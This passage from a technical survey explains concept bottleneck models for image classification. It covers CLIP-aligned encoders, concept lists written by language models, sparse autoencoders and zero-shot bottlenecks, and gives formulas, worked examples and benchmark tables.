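A low score is ambiguous too. Moayeri and colleagues suggest that the encoders may not represent what distinguishes one digit from another. The problem could also lie in CLIP, whose own trouble with handwritten digits suggests that its vectors for them are poor, or in the aligner, which may not preserve the differences between digits because it was trained on ImageNet. A linear probe trained on labelled digits would show whether the encoder's features contain the information needed to tell digits apart.

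Bensaid, Ben Ayed and colleagues (2026), in *Text Is Just Another Shot in Vision-Language Models*, separate the two factors with a simple model. The images of class c scatter around an unknown centre m_c with variance σ² in each direction, and the text vector t_c misses the same centre with variance τ². Given n labelled images with average x̄_c, and no other prior information, the best estimate of the centre is

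(n x̄_c + κ t_c) / (n + κ), where κ = σ² / τ².

The class name therefore counts as κ extra images. With four labelled images, the name carries half the weight if κ is 4 and a fifth if κ is 1. A name is worth more when it lies close to the centre of its class, or when the images are widely scattered, since each image is then a less accurate estimate of that centre. Bensaid and colleagues estimate that a class name is worth four to eight images for CLIP-type models, but only about one for DINOv2 with a lightweight text connection. DINOv2 groups images of a class tightly, so even a fairly small error in the name's position makes it less useful than an image.

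*LeVLJEPA* (2026) compares ways to train image-text models and shows the same distinction. CLIP-type training did better at zero-shot classification, but this advantage disappeared when linear probes classified the images directly. Zero-shot accuracy alone is therefore a poor way to rank vision encoders.

### Where text-aligned frozen encoders stand now

The 2023 encoders were small, and CLIP ViT-B/16 is no longer a strong baseline. Bensaid and colleagues measured its average zero-shot accuracy over 11 datasets at 65.3%, compared with 83.8% for PE-Core-L, a larger and much newer model. The best frozen encoders are now connected to text by training a text encoder to fit them, as in dino.txt, instead of by an affine map into CLIP.

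The table gives zero-shot accuracy in per cent. ImageNet-A contains photographs that earlier classifiers misclassified, ImageNet-R contains drawings, sculptures and other renditions, and ObjectNet shows household objects in unusual positions. The figures for models with 0.3 billion parameters come from *DINOv3*, and those for the larger models come from *Perception Encoder* (2025), which introduced PE-Core.

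| Model | Vision parameters (billions) | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.3 | 76.6 | 77.5 | 89.0 | 72.3 |
| EVA-02-CLIP | 0.3 | 80.4 | 82.9 | 93.2 | 78.5 |
| DINOv2 with text | 0.3 | 81.6 | 83.2 | 88.8 | 74.5 |
| DINOv3 with text | 0.3 | 82.3 | 85.4 | 93.0 | 80.5 |
| SigLIP 2 | 0.3 | 83.1 | 84.3 | 95.7 | 84.4 |
| PE-Core | 0.3 | 83.5 | 89.0 | 95.2 | 84.7 |
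| SigLIP 2, largest | 1.1 | 85.0 | 90.5 | 96.6 | 88.0 |
| PE-Core, largest | 1.9 | 85.4 | 92.6 | 96.5 | 88.2 |
| LiT-22B | 21.7 | 85.9 | 90.1 | 96.0 | 87.6 |

DINOv3 with text scores well above the original CLIP of the same size. It is close to the best on ImageNet, where it trails PE-Core by about one point, but it trails PE-Core by about four points on ObjectNet. Its biggest gains over the DINOv2 version are on ImageNet-R and ObjectNet. In tests that Huang and colleagues published in September 2026, PE-Core and SigLIP 2 still had the best average zero-shot accuracy over ImageNet and its variants.

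LiT-22B has the highest ImageNet score in the table, even though its vision encoder was frozen during locked-image tuning. But it is more than ten times the size of the largest PE-Core model, and it relies on a private Google image collection that *Perception Encoder* describes as probably tuned for ImageNet.

The ObjectNet figures somewhat overstate how well all of these models perform, because the usual test covers only the 113 of its 313 classes that also occur in ImageNet. On all 313, the largest PE-Core model falls from 88.2% to 79.0%, and the 0.3-billion-parameter version from 84.7% to 74.3%. The DINOv3 comparison lists the same ObjectNet figures for PE-Core and SigLIP 2 as the 113-class test, so its 80.5% is presumably for those classes too. Scores are expected to fall when there are more names to choose from, but the lower figures are a better starting point for anyone using an aligned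 encoder with a long list of unusual concepts.

On ImageNet, at least, DINOv3's remaining gap seems to come from the connection to text, because Huang and colleagues got 87.1% with a linear probe on its frozen features and 87.2% with one on those of a PE-Core model of about the same size. A few labelled images can make up for much of the missing alignment. Bensaid and colleagues trained a linear probe on a smaller DINOv3 encoder without using any text. It averaged 62.0% over the 11 datasets with one image per class and 83.1% with eight, while PE-Core-L reached 83.8% from class names alone.

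## How is a bottleneck built from concepts described in text?

An aligned encoder can score an image for any phrase. A builder can turn it into a bottleneck with only a list of phrases and a layer that predicts classes from their scores. Moayeri and colleagues built a small example in 2023. Later work builds on four larger designs published between 2022 and 2024, which differ mainly in who or what writes the list and how they score each concept.

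### The RIVAL10 bottleneck

RIVAL10 is a set of ImageNet photographs sorted into ten classes, including trucks and ships, with human labels for 28 attributes such as colours and parts. Moayeri and colleagues used an aligned ResNet-50 to score each image against the 28 attribute names, then trained a linear layer to predict its class from those scores. They kept the attribute labels for checking.

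The linear layer has only 280 weights and ten biases. The finished model classified 93.8% of images correctly, compared with 94.5% for a linear classifier that received the human attribute labels instead of the scores.

Moayeri and colleagues checked the scores themselves using AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which is the probability that a random image with the attribute scores higher than a random image without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. For example, if two striped images score 0.30 and 0.22 for "striped" and two plain ones score 0.25 and 0.18, three of the four possible pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.75. The mean over the 28 attributes was 0.8, and 72% of them reached at least 0.75. AUROC was highest for parts, some of which came close to 1, and lowest for colours.

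So for a typical attribute, about one pair in five was in the wrong order, yet class predictions were almost as accurate as with human labels. This could be because a linear layer can average out errors across 28 noisy scores. But the ResNet-50 had also learned ImageNet's classes from labels, and its attribute scores may partly reflect what it learned about those classes. *Improving Concept Alignment in Vision-Language Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) reports a wider gap between class and concept accuracy for CLIP on RIVAL with 18 concepts, where 95.6% of the class predictions were right but only 58.9% of the concept predictions.

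### Reading a concept's share of the prediction

The total that the linear layer computes for a class, including the bias, is the class's logit. Moayeri and colleagues summarise the part played by concept i, with score c_i and weight w_i, as its share of the logit:

share_i = w_i c_i / Σ_j |w_j c_j|

Suppose an image scores 0.30, 0.25 and 0.20 for three concepts, and a class gives them weights of 10, 4 and −5. The products are 3, 1 and −1. Their absolute values add up to 5, so the concepts' shares are 60%, 20% and −20%.

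If we now subtract 0.20 from every score, the products become 1, 0.2 and 0, so the shares become 83%, 17% and 0. The sum of the products falls from 3 to 1.2, but adding 1.8 to the bias restores the logit. The same correction works for every image, because the subtraction always lowers this class's sum by 0.20 × (10 + 4 − 5) = 1.8. With a corresponding correction for each of the other classes, the model makes the same predictions as before, even though the third concept now appears to play no part instead of counting against the class.

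A share therefore depends on which score counts as zero. With cosine similarities this choice is fairly arbitrary, because CLIP usually gives a positive similarity even when the concept is absent. A common remedy is to subtract each concept's average score over the training images, so that a contribution measures how the image differs from an average one. Comparing two images avoids the problem. Concept i contributes w_i(c_i − c_i′) to the difference between their logits, where c_i′ is the second image's score, so any constant subtracted from both scores cancels.

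Moayeri and colleagues used shares to explain why their bottleneck mistook a truck for a ship. The concept whose share differed most between the two logits was "blue". The photograph had a lot of blue sky, and they suggest the model had learned to associate blue with ships because of the water and sky around them. This explanation is plausible, but the shares alone don't establish it, since a different zero point could change the ranking of the concepts. A more direct test would set the "blue" score to its average value, rerun the linear layer and see whether the prediction changed to "truck".

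### Getting a language model to write the list

RIVAL10 came with a suitable list of attributes, but most datasets don't. In *Label-free Concept Bottleneck Models*, Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) used GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, to write the list. For each class, they asked for the most important features for recognising it, the things most commonly seen around it, and its superclasses. Each prompt contained two worked examples, and they ran each prompt twice and merged the answers. GPT-3's list for "scuba diver" included a wet suit, flippers and a diving tank.

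Asking for things seen around the class puts background concepts into the bottleneck on purpose. The list for CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny photographs in ten classes, included "a gas station" and "a food bowl". Such concepts can help on ordinary test images, but a model that gives them large weights may fail when the surroundings change.

The raw list is long and repetitive, so Oikarinen and colleagues apply five filters. They started one CIFAR-10 run with 177 concepts:

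1. **Length.** They delete anything over 30 characters. This removed three concepts and left 174.
2. **Similarity to a class name.** They delete concepts whose text similarity to any class name is above 0.85, according to a combination of CLIP's text encoder and a general sentence encoder. Otherwise the model could explain that an image shows a cat because it shows "a cat". This left 164. It also removed "animal", which was too close to "dog".
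3. **Similarity to another concept.** Above 0.9, they keep only one of the two. "The ocean" went because the list already had "the sea". This left 154.
4. **Presence in the training images.** They average the five highest CLIP scores for the concept and delete it if the average falls below a cut-off, which was 0.25 for CIFAR-10 and 0.28 for ImageNet. This left 147.
5. **Fit.** After training the concept scores, they delete any concept whose score matches CLIP's too poorly on held-out images (a similarity below 0.45, on the measure described below). This removed "a wheel" and four others, and left 142.

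The fourth filter can remove concepts that are present in the images, because it depends on what CLIP can recognise. It removed "legs" and "long legs" for CIFAR-10, although the dataset contains horses and deer. CLIP generally gives low scores to CIFAR-10's small, blurred images, so the cut-off had to be lower for this dataset.

This filtering improves the explanations. Without filters, the three largest weights for "automobile" belonged to "cars", "car" and "a car". The filters also save memory, since the unfiltered ImageNet list had 9,087 concepts, too many for Oikarinen and colleagues' hardware. None of the filtering improves accuracy. The CIFAR-10 model got 86.3% with all five filters and 86.6% with none.

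### Learning a score for each concept

Label-free CBM (concept bottleneck model) works with any frozen encoder. It learns a separate direction for each concept in the encoder's own feature space, using CLIP's scores as the target, rather than translating the features into CLIP's space.

CLIP first scores all N training images for concept i, which gives a list p_i of N numbers. A projection matrix W_c turns the encoder's features f(x) into concept scores W_c f(x), and the scores for concept i on the same images form a second list, q_i. Both lists are rescaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, written p̄_i and q̄_i, and every entry is cubed. Training adjusts W_c to maximise the cosine similarity of the results, summed over all concepts:

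sim_i = (q̄_i³ · p̄_i³) / (‖q̄_i³‖ ‖p̄_i³‖)

Cubing keeps the sign of each entry but gives extreme images far more influence. Suppose one image is three standard deviations above the mean in both lists and another is one above. Without cubing, the first adds 3 × 3 = 9 to the product in the numerator and the second adds 1. Cubing raises the first contribution to 27 × 27 = 729 and leaves the second at 1. Cubing makes sense if most images don't show the concept and the small differences between their CLIP scores are mostly noise.

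Oikarinen and colleagues tested the measure on the output units of an ImageNet classifier, where the right name for each unit is known. Averaged over four sets of images, the name with the highest cubed similarity was right 63% of the time, compared with 10% for plain cosine similarity. However, the rescaling discards the overall level of the scores, so the model learns which images show more of a concept than others, but not the point at which the concept counts as present.

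Once fitted, the aligner of Moayeri and colleagues can score a new phrase immediately, whereas adding a concept to Label-free CBM requires retraining the projection and the final layer. However, Label-free CBM fits each direction to its own concept using images from the target task, so it doesn't depend on a map fitted to ImageNet. Before any rescaling, both methods use only linear functions of the frozen features.

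### The sparse final layer

With thousands of concepts, an ordinary linear layer would give nearly every concept some weight in every class. Label-free CBM therefore adds a penalty to the class loss:

class loss + λ [ (1 − α) · ½ Σ w² + α Σ |w| ]

The sum of absolute values pushes most weights to exactly zero. Oikarinen and colleagues set α to 0.99 and chose λ so that each class kept 25 to 35 non-zero weights. They standardise the concept scores before calculating each concept's contribution, so a score of zero means the training average. When a below-average score makes an important contribution, the explanation puts "NOT" before the concept. For one red-headed woodpecker, "a red head" contributed most, and the lack of "a rosy breast" also helped.

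Label-free CBM reached 72.0% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 76.1% for the original ResNet-50. Across five datasets, its accuracy was 2.4 to 5.0 percentage points below that of the original models. A fairer comparison may be the original features with an equally sparse final layer, since sparsity alone lowers accuracy. Label-free CBM was 3 to 7 points better than that baseline on three datasets and about 2 points worse on the other two, ImageNet and the bird photographs. The encoder for the birds, however, had already trained on the same 200 species, so its features suited the task before anyone added concepts.

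Making the final layer dense raised ImageNet accuracy to 74.1%. It also made the explanations almost useless, because the ten largest contributions accounted for very little of the prediction.

Oikarinen and colleagues paid crowdworkers to look at the ten highest-scoring images for each of the 4,505 ImageNet concepts. The workers agreed that the concept described the images in 76% of ratings, compared with 65% for ordinary ResNet-50 units with automatically chosen names. This is a fairly easy test, because it leaves out images with middling scores.

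Users can also edit the weights by hand. In one case the model mistook a hamper for a shopping basket, although it had given the image a high score for "made of rope or string". Raising that concept's weight for hampers and lowering it for shopping baskets fixed the mistake. Five such edits changed ten of the 4.5 million weights, which corrected the predictions for 38 validation images and introduced errors on 17 others. Overall accuracy rose from 71.98% to 72.02%. This small gain may be overstated, because Oikarinen and colleagues seem to have picked the edits by their effect on the same validation images.

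A more serious problem is that the explanations changed when GPT-3 generated the ImageNet concept list again. Accuracy hardly changed (71.9%), but the new model's explanations for the same images used partly different concepts, with different contributions. An explanation of this kind therefore describes one of many models that would predict about equally well, and other sets of concepts could support the same prediction.

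### Concept banks and the residual

Oikarinen and colleagues were improving on *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou, 2022), which converts a trained network into a bottleneck using a concept bank, a stored collection of concept vectors. A concept's score is f(x) · c_i / ‖c_i‖², which measures how far the image's features f(x) extend along the concept's vector c_i, in units of that vector's length. Only a sparse linear layer then needs training on the task.

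The vectors can come from labelled examples, as in the method of Kim and colleagues, with 50 pairs of images per concept. The examples don't have to come from the training set. For a skin-cancer classifier, Yuksekgonul and colleagues took eight clinical concepts from a different collection of skin images. On the classifier's original dataset, the bottleneck's AUROC was 0.947, compared with 0.963 for the full network. On a second dataset, the bottleneck's AUROC was considerably lower, at 0.736 compared with 0.821, although they say that it matched the full network there too.

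The vectors can also come from running phrases through CLIP's text encoder. Yuksekgonul and colleagues took the phrases from ConceptNet, a public database of everyday facts such as "a cat has whiskers", which gave 527 concepts for the 100 classes of CIFAR-100. ConceptNet works for common objects but not for unusual names. When Oikarinen and colleagues tried it on the bird species, accuracy fell to 2%, because the database contains no facts about birds like the groove-billed ani. The text version of post-hoc CBM also needs CLIP's own image encoder, but an aligner removes this requirement.

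If the concepts aren't sufficient for the task, Yuksekgonul and colleagues add a residual, a second linear layer that works directly on the features:

logits = g(concept scores) + r(features)

Yuksekgonul and colleagues train g first and freeze it, so the residual r learns only to correct g's mistakes. On CIFAR-100, accuracy was 70.1% with CLIP's features, 60.0% with the text-based bottleneck, and 69.1% with the bottleneck plus the residual. The residual recovered about nine of the ten percentage points lost, but no named concept explains its part of the prediction. They found that it mostly changed predictions the bottleneck had got wrong. They also accept that the residual may dominate if the concept bank is poor, which is when users would most want to know what the model relied on.

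### Choosing concepts class by class

LaBo, short for Language Guided Bottlenecks, keeps the bottleneck intact and spends its effort on choosing better concepts. Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues (2022), in *Language in a Bottle*, had GPT-3 write 500 sentences about each class. A smaller language model split them into short phrases, and a text search removed the class names. For class y, LaBo then picks a set C_y of 50 phrases from the candidates S_y by maximising

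α Σ_{c ∈ C_y} D(c) + β Σ_{s ∈ S_y} max_{c ∈ C_y} cos(s, c).

The first sum rewards phrases that single out a few classes. To compute D(c), LaBo averages CLIP's score for phrase c over the training images of each class, then divides each average by the sum of the averages to get a fraction s(y|c). Then D(c) = Σ_y s(y|c) ln s(y|c). With three classes, a phrase that fits all of them equally gets −1.10, while one with fractions of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 scores higher, at −0.64. The second sum rewards variety, because it is large only if every candidate has a similar phrase in the chosen set. Each extra phrase adds less as the set grows, a property called submodularity. For objectives with this property, picking the best remaining phrase one at a time comes reasonably close to the best possible set.

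LaBo's concept scores are the dot products of CLIP's image and text vectors, with no further training of CLIP. The final layer starts with higher weights between each class and the phrases GPT-3 wrote for it, which helps when there are few training images. With one image per class, LaBo averaged 63.4% accuracy over 11 datasets, compared with 51.7% for a linear probe. The two were about equal with four images per class, and with all the training data the probe scored 87.4% and LaBo 85.7%.

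Much of the early advantage probably comes from using any text at all. The probe used none, and with CLIP-type models even a bare class name can stand in for several labelled images. Selecting phrases carefully also matters mainly when data are scarce. Choosing them at random from the same candidates lost about four points with one image per class, but less than one point with the full training sets.

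Some of the chosen phrases describe things a photograph can't show. One of the top three concepts for the arctic tern was that it breeds in Greenland, Iceland and northern Russia. The top concepts for the Barberton daisy included a scientific name for the dandelion. CLIP still scores every image against such phrases, and the final layer can use those scores if they happen to differ between classes.

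### Labels from an object detector

The methods so far rely on CLIP to score how strongly an image shows a concept. *VLG-CBM* (Srivastava, Yan and Weng, 2024) uses an object detector instead. It generates candidate concepts with the prompts of Label-free CBM and passes them to Grounding DINO, which draws boxes around whatever a phrase describes. If the detector finds "black wings" in an image with a confidence above 0.15, the image gets the label 1 for that concept, and otherwise 0. The method drops concepts that the detector never finds, which removes many non-visual ones such as "loud music".

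A linear layer on the frozen features then learns to predict these labels, much as in the original bottleneck, except that a machine assigns the labels. Srivastava and colleagues also use the boxes to make extra training data, sometimes cropping an image to one box and training the model to predict only that concept.

For each training image, the detector checks only for the concepts that the language model listed for that image's class. If the list for gulls includes "hooked bill" and the list for hawks doesn't, every hawk gets a 0 for "hooked bill", whatever its bill looks like. The concept labels can therefore be wrong, and they contain information about the class, even if the detector makes no mistakes.

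Srivastava and colleagues also limit how many concepts each class can use. They measure this by the number of effective concepts (NEC), which is the average number of non-zero weights per class. A low NEC shortens explanations and reduces leakage, since even random concepts can support an accurate classifier if there are enough of them. At an NEC of 5, with a ResNet-50 backbone, VLG-CBM reached 73.2% accuracy on ImageNet and Label-free CBM reached 60.3%. This limit is difficult for Label-free CBM, which normally uses 25 to 35 non-zero weights per class and reaches 72.0%.

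They then tested whether the five largest weights explain a prediction by deleting all the other weights and counting how many predictions changed on the bird photographs. This changed 49% of predictions for Label-free CBM and 81% for LaBo. It changed only 0.1% for VLG-CBM, but that model had only about five weights per class to begin with. In one of their LaBo examples, the five largest contributions were 0.02 each and the remaining concepts together contributed 41.25, so the top five explained almost nothing about the prediction.

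### The designs compared

| Method | Source of concepts | Source of scores | Trained parts | Bottleneck size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RIVAL10 bottleneck | Attribute names from the dataset | Similarity of aligned features to CLIP text vectors | Aligner, linear layer | 28 |
| Post-hoc CBM, from examples | Datasets with concept labels | Features projected onto vectors fitted to examples | Concept vectors, sparse layer, optional residual | 8 to 170 |
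| Post-hoc CBM, from text | ConceptNet | CLIP image features projected onto CLIP text vectors | Sparse layer, optional residual | 206 to 822 |
| Label-free CBM | GPT-3, then five filters | Projection fitted to CLIP's scores | Projection, sparse layer | 128 to 4,505 |
| LaBo | GPT-3, then selection per class | CLIP image and text vectors | Linear layer | 50 per class |
| VLG-CBM | Language model, then detector | Layer fitted to the detector's labels | Concept layer, sparse layer | All detected concepts, about 5 used per class |

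Researchers still use several of these as baselines in 2026. Yan, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Truly Grounds a Concept?*, compare their new model with twelve others, including Label-free CBM, VLG-CBM and the version of post-hoc CBM that learns from labelled examples. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) runs the official Label-free CBM code. LaBo now appears more often as background. *Relational Bottleneck Models* (2026) credits LaBo, post-hoc CBM and Label-free CBM with the breakthrough that later work built on, but Yan and colleagues leave LaBo out of their comparison. Alshami and colleagues cite LaBo and Label-free CBM but test five newer models instead.

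Yan and colleagues compared all the methods using the same CLIP encoder, a larger one than most of the original papers used. On photographs of food, Label-free CBM, VLG-CBM and post-hoc CBM all came within 1.4 points of a linear probe, which got 93.1%. On real birds, they scored 2 to 8 points below the probe's 84.4%. The results differed much more on FunnyBirds, a set of computer-generated birds whose classes are combinations of invented parts. The probe got 78.8%, VLG-CBM 81.0%, post-hoc CBM 58.9% and Label-free CBM only 19.8%. Label-free CBM depends entirely on CLIP's scores for descriptions of those parts, while VLG-CBM's concept labels also draw on the class of each training image.

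## Can a bottleneck do without a concept list, class labels or CLIP?

The bottlenecks described so far need a list of concepts written in advance and class labels to fit the final layer. Most also need CLIP or a similar image-text model to score the concepts. Newer methods remove these requirements, usually one at a time, but often reintroduce some of the same supervision in another form.

### Finding the concepts before naming them

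A concept list written in advance may include things the encoder can't detect. In *Discover-then-Name*, Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024) therefore first looked for directions already present in CLIP's image features, then for words to describe them.

They found the directions with a sparse autoencoder. This network turns a feature vector a into a much longer list of activations z, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the features from that list:

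z = max(0, W_Eᵀ a),  â = W_Dᵀ z

Each unit has its own dictionary vector, a row of W_D, and the rebuilt vector â is the sum of these vectors multiplied by their activations. Training minimises

‖â − a‖² + λ Σ_i z_i.

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second penalises the total activation, which pushes most units to zero. Suppose the dictionary contains (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), all of length 1. The features (3, 4) can be written as 3 times the first vector plus 4 times the second, with a penalty of 7λ, or as 5 times the third, with a penalty of 5λ. If many images have features in that third direction, giving it its own unit reduces the total penalty. The hope is that these directions match things a person would recognise, but the loss doesn't require this.

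Rao and colleagues trained the autoencoder without labels on CC3M, which contains about three million web images. To name a unit, they ran the 20,000 most frequent English words through CLIP's text encoder and chose the word whose vector had the highest cosine similarity with the unit's dictionary vector. The dictionary vector is the direction the decoder produces when only that unit is active, so the comparison makes sense. The names included "turquoise", "sunglasses" and "asleep", and the top images for "asleep" showed several different species sleeping.

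Every unit gets a name this way, even if no word fits it well. Rao and colleagues therefore sampled units with high, medium and low similarity to their names and showed people the images that activated each one most. People found these images more consistent than the top images for CLIP's ordinary features. The images were less consistent for units with lower similarity to their names, so a poorly matched unit may not represent a single recognisable thing.

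The last step is to fit a sparse linear layer to class labels. Only this layer needs training for a new task, since the autoencoder and the names stay the same for every dataset. Sammani, Fischer and Deligiannis (2026) report in *CLIP-Free, Label Free, Unsupervised Concept Bottleneck Models* that Discover-then-Name classified 72.9% of ImageNet images correctly with a CLIP ResNet-50, compared with 67.5% for Label-free CBM. The method doesn't need a list written for the task, but it still uses class labels, a general word list and what CLIP learned from captions.

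### AnyBottle: keeping only the concepts a task needs

An autoencoder may have thousands of units, far more than anyone can check. *AnyBottle*, published in October 2026, starts with 8,192 units and picks a small set for each task. A "teacher" guides the choice. This is an ordinary two-layer network trained on the same frozen features, and the bottleneck should reproduce its outputs. The procedure is as follows:

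1. Train the teacher with class labels. Record its outputs for all training images in a matrix Y, with one row per image and one column per class.
2. Run each image through the autoencoder, which gives every unit one activation per image patch. Keep the largest as the image's score for that unit. The scores of unit j over all images form the list c_j.
3. Using least squares, predict Y from the scores of the units chosen so far plus a constant. The part of Y left unexplained is the residual, R.
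4. Take the images with the largest residuals. Find the patches that matter to the teacher's output for the correct class but not to the bottleneck's. Shortlist the units that are strongly active on such patches in several images.
5. Score each shortlisted unit by s_j = ‖c_jᵀ R‖ / ‖c_j‖ and add the one with the highest score.
6. Retrain the bottleneck's linear layer and return to step 3. Stop when the bottleneck is about as accurate as the teacher, when no useful candidates remain or when progress stalls.
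7. Retrain the linear layer on the class labels with nested dropout. At each training step, pick a random number l and set every unit after the first l to zero, in the order of selection.
8. Name the chosen units.

As an example of step 5, suppose one class has residuals of 2, −1 and −1 on three images. A unit with scores (1, 0, 0) gets 2 / 1 = 2, so it is a better choice than a unit with scores (1, 1, 0), which gets (2 − 1) / √2 ≈ 0.71. The second unit's result is lower because the unit is equally active on an image where the class output should be higher and on one where it should be lower.

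Nested dropout forces the layer to predict from the first few concepts alone. At prediction time, the model can add concepts in order and stop once its confidence is high enough. It passed 90% confidence after two concepts for one gorilla photograph, but needed 14 to reach 95% for a polar bear.

Naming comes last because it is too resource-intensive for 8,192 units but practical for a few dozen. An automated agent called MAIA proposes a description of each unit and tests it, for example by editing images to see whether the unit responds to colour or shape. MAIA's names can still be wrong. It named one unit after fuel nozzles, although several of the images that activated the unit probably showed chainsaw handles.

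The table shows how many concepts the method kept and how far the bottleneck's accuracy was from the teacher's, in percentage points. The last two columns come from a version that picked each new unit at random.

| Dataset | Concepts | Gap to teacher | Concepts, random choice | Gap, random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagenette (10 ImageNet classes) | 34 | +0.3 | 185 | +0.2 |
| 10 dog breeds | 37 | −1.8 | 129 | −1.4 |
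| 15 machines | 110 | +0.3 | 265 | +0.4 |
| 20 animals and machines | 76 | −0.3 | 150 | −0.9 |
| 102 flowers | 166 | +1.1 | 231 | +1.0 |
| 7 skin lesions | 447 | −2.2 | 428 | −11.7 |

AnyBottle used fewer concepts than Label-free CBM, Discover-then-Name and two other bottlenecks on all but one dataset. Each method had its own encoder and teacher, so raw accuracies aren't comparable. AnyBottle's accuracy gap to its teacher was no larger than the others' except on skin lesions, where Discover-then-Name had a smaller gap with about ten times as many concepts. A linear probe on the same autoencoder needed 16 to 60 times as many units as AnyBottle on five of the six datasets.

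Excluding the skin lesions, the random version was about as accurate on average but used more than twice as many concepts. So for ordinary photographs, the selection rule mainly makes the bottleneck smaller. This is still useful, because a person can check 34 names but not several thousand.

AnyBottle doesn't need concept labels, but it uses class labels to train the teacher, find the important patches and fit the final layer. Class labels also affect the pool of concepts, because the reported version fine-tunes the autoencoder on each task so that the teacher gives similar outputs for rebuilt and original features. Without this fine-tuning, the gap on skin lesions was −12.4 points. The image experiments use a modified CLIP as the encoder, but the method doesn't require CLIP. The text experiments used a language model instead, and AnyBottle classified news articles with about 94 concepts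 as accurately as a probe on 31,477 units (90.4%).

The bottleneck also inherits the teacher's faults. If the teacher recognises boats by the water around them, a unit for water will reduce the residual, and the method will select it.

### One geometry for written and discovered concepts

Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025), in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, argue that bottlenecks and sparse autoencoders do the same thing in different ways. Each chooses a set of directions D_1, …, D_c in feature space. If the concept scores can't be negative, the vectors these directions can produce are

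{ α_1 D_1 + … + α_c D_c, with every α_i ≥ 0 },

which is a cone. For example, (1, 0) and (1, 1) define a wedge. The vector (2, 1) lies inside it, because it is their sum. The vector (0, 1) lies outside, because producing it would require subtracting (1, 0). On this view, the original bottleneck chooses its cone using human labels, Label-free CBM uses phrases from a language model, and Discover-then-Name uses whatever helps to rebuild the features. The description fits Label-free CBM only loosely, because its standardised scores can be negative.

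Rocchi and colleagues suggest checking whether combinations of a few directions found by an autoencoder can reproduce the directions of concepts that people have already defined. The combinations have to be small because thousands of directions together might produce almost any vector. This check is useful because autoencoders are unstable. Small changes to the sparsity penalty or the number of units can produce a very different dictionary that rebuilds the features equally well, so the loss gives no reason to prefer one over the other. If a dictionary fails the check, that is a reason to doubt its other concepts too. The check needs reference concepts, so it depends on human judgement about what counts as a concept.

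### Predicting classes without labelled examples

CLIP can classify images from class names alone, and a bottleneck can borrow this ability. Yamaguchi, Nishida and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-shot Concept Bottleneck Models*, do this without training anything. Their method, Z-CBM, relies on a bank of about five million noun phrases taken from image captions. For each new image with CLIP vector v, it works in three steps:

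1. Find the 2,048 phrases whose text vectors are most similar to v, and make them the columns of a matrix F.
2. Find the weights w that minimise ‖v − F w‖² + λ Σ_i |w_i|. This is a sparse regression known as the lasso, and it removes many phrases that nearly repeat one another.
3. Compare the rebuilt vector F w with the text vector of each class name, and choose the most similar class.

A phrase's contribution to a class is proportional to its weight times its similarity to the class name, with the same scale for all classes. For a photograph of a West Highland white terrier in clothes, the phrases with the largest weights included "white wheaten dog" and "cosy doggy jumper". "Maltese dog terrier" had a negative weight.

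Averaged over 12 datasets, Z-CBM classified 54.3% of images correctly, compared with 53.7% for the same CLIP model used directly. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that text vectors lie closer to other text vectors than image vectors do, so rebuilding an image's vector from text vectors makes it easier to compare with class names. The advantage disappeared with stronger models. The best model they tried scored 83.9% on ImageNet when used directly and 83.4% through the bottleneck.

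ImageNet accuracy also rose with the size of the bank, from 61.5% with 45,000 phrases to 62.7% with five million. GPT-3's list of about 4,000 ImageNet concepts gave 59.2%. The increase doesn't show that the extra phrases explain the images better. CLIP's vectors here have 512 entries, and 2,048 phrase vectors with freely chosen weights can normally reproduce any such vector. Only the penalty prevents this, and the default λ is just 0.00001. The closer F w gets to v, the closer the bottleneck's prediction gets to CLIP's own, whatever the phrases mean.

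Yamaguchi and colleagues also measured how accurately Z-CBM predicts concepts, using the 312 bird attributes as the concept bank. Its accuracy was 60.5%, compared with 71.6% for a bottleneck trained on the human attribute labels. These figures aren't comparable with the 3% concept error that Koh and colleagues reported, because they used a smaller, cleaned-up set of labels.

Z-CBM has to run a new search and a new regression for every image. Ozdemir, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts*, replace both with one learned matrix A, in a method called EZPC. Each column of A stands for a concept and starts as that concept's CLIP text vector. The matrix turns both the image vector v and the class-name vector t_k into concept scores:

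c_x = Aᵀ v,  c_k = Aᵀ t_k

Each concept's contribution to class k is the image's score for that concept times the class's score for it. The total for class k is the sum of these contributions.

Training balances two losses. One is the mean squared difference between A and the original text vectors, which keeps each column close to the phrase it is named after. The other, multiplied by λ, measures how far the class probabilities computed from concepts are from CLIP's. Ozdemir and colleagues trained A on images from 80% of the classes and tested it on all the classes. The table gives the harmonic mean, in per cent, of the accuracies on the training and held-out classes. This mean is low if either accuracy is low.

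| Dataset | CLIP | EZPC | Z-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 40.8 | 40.3 | 36.5 |
| 100 ImageNet classes | 69.3 | 68.2 | 58.5 |
| Birds | 47.4 | 46.5 | 18.9 |
| ImageNet | 53.0 | 48.1 | 46.2 |
| Places365 (scenes) | 36.2 | 35.2 | 35.7 |

Z-CBM does much worse here than in its own paper, especially on birds. Ozdemir and colleagues ran it on a different CLIP model, a ResNet-50, with its default settings, which may not suit that model. The difference in speed is less doubtful, since EZPC took 5.9 milliseconds per image, almost the same as CLIP alone, and Z-CBM took 542.

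Raising λ can improve accuracy while making the concepts less meaningful. On the 100 ImageNet classes, raising it from 1 to 100 increased the harmonic mean from 68.2% to 69.2%, almost exactly CLIP's result. But for a photograph of an indigo bunting, a small blue bird, the top concepts changed from "a vibrant blue color" and "a blue body" to a list that included a whiptail lizard and a radiator cap. This is unsurprising because the total for a class equals v · (A Aᵀ) t_k, so the bottleneck ranks the classes exactly as CLIP does if A Aᵀ is a multiple of the identity matrix. Many matrices A meet this condition, and most of them have columns unrelated to the listed phrases.

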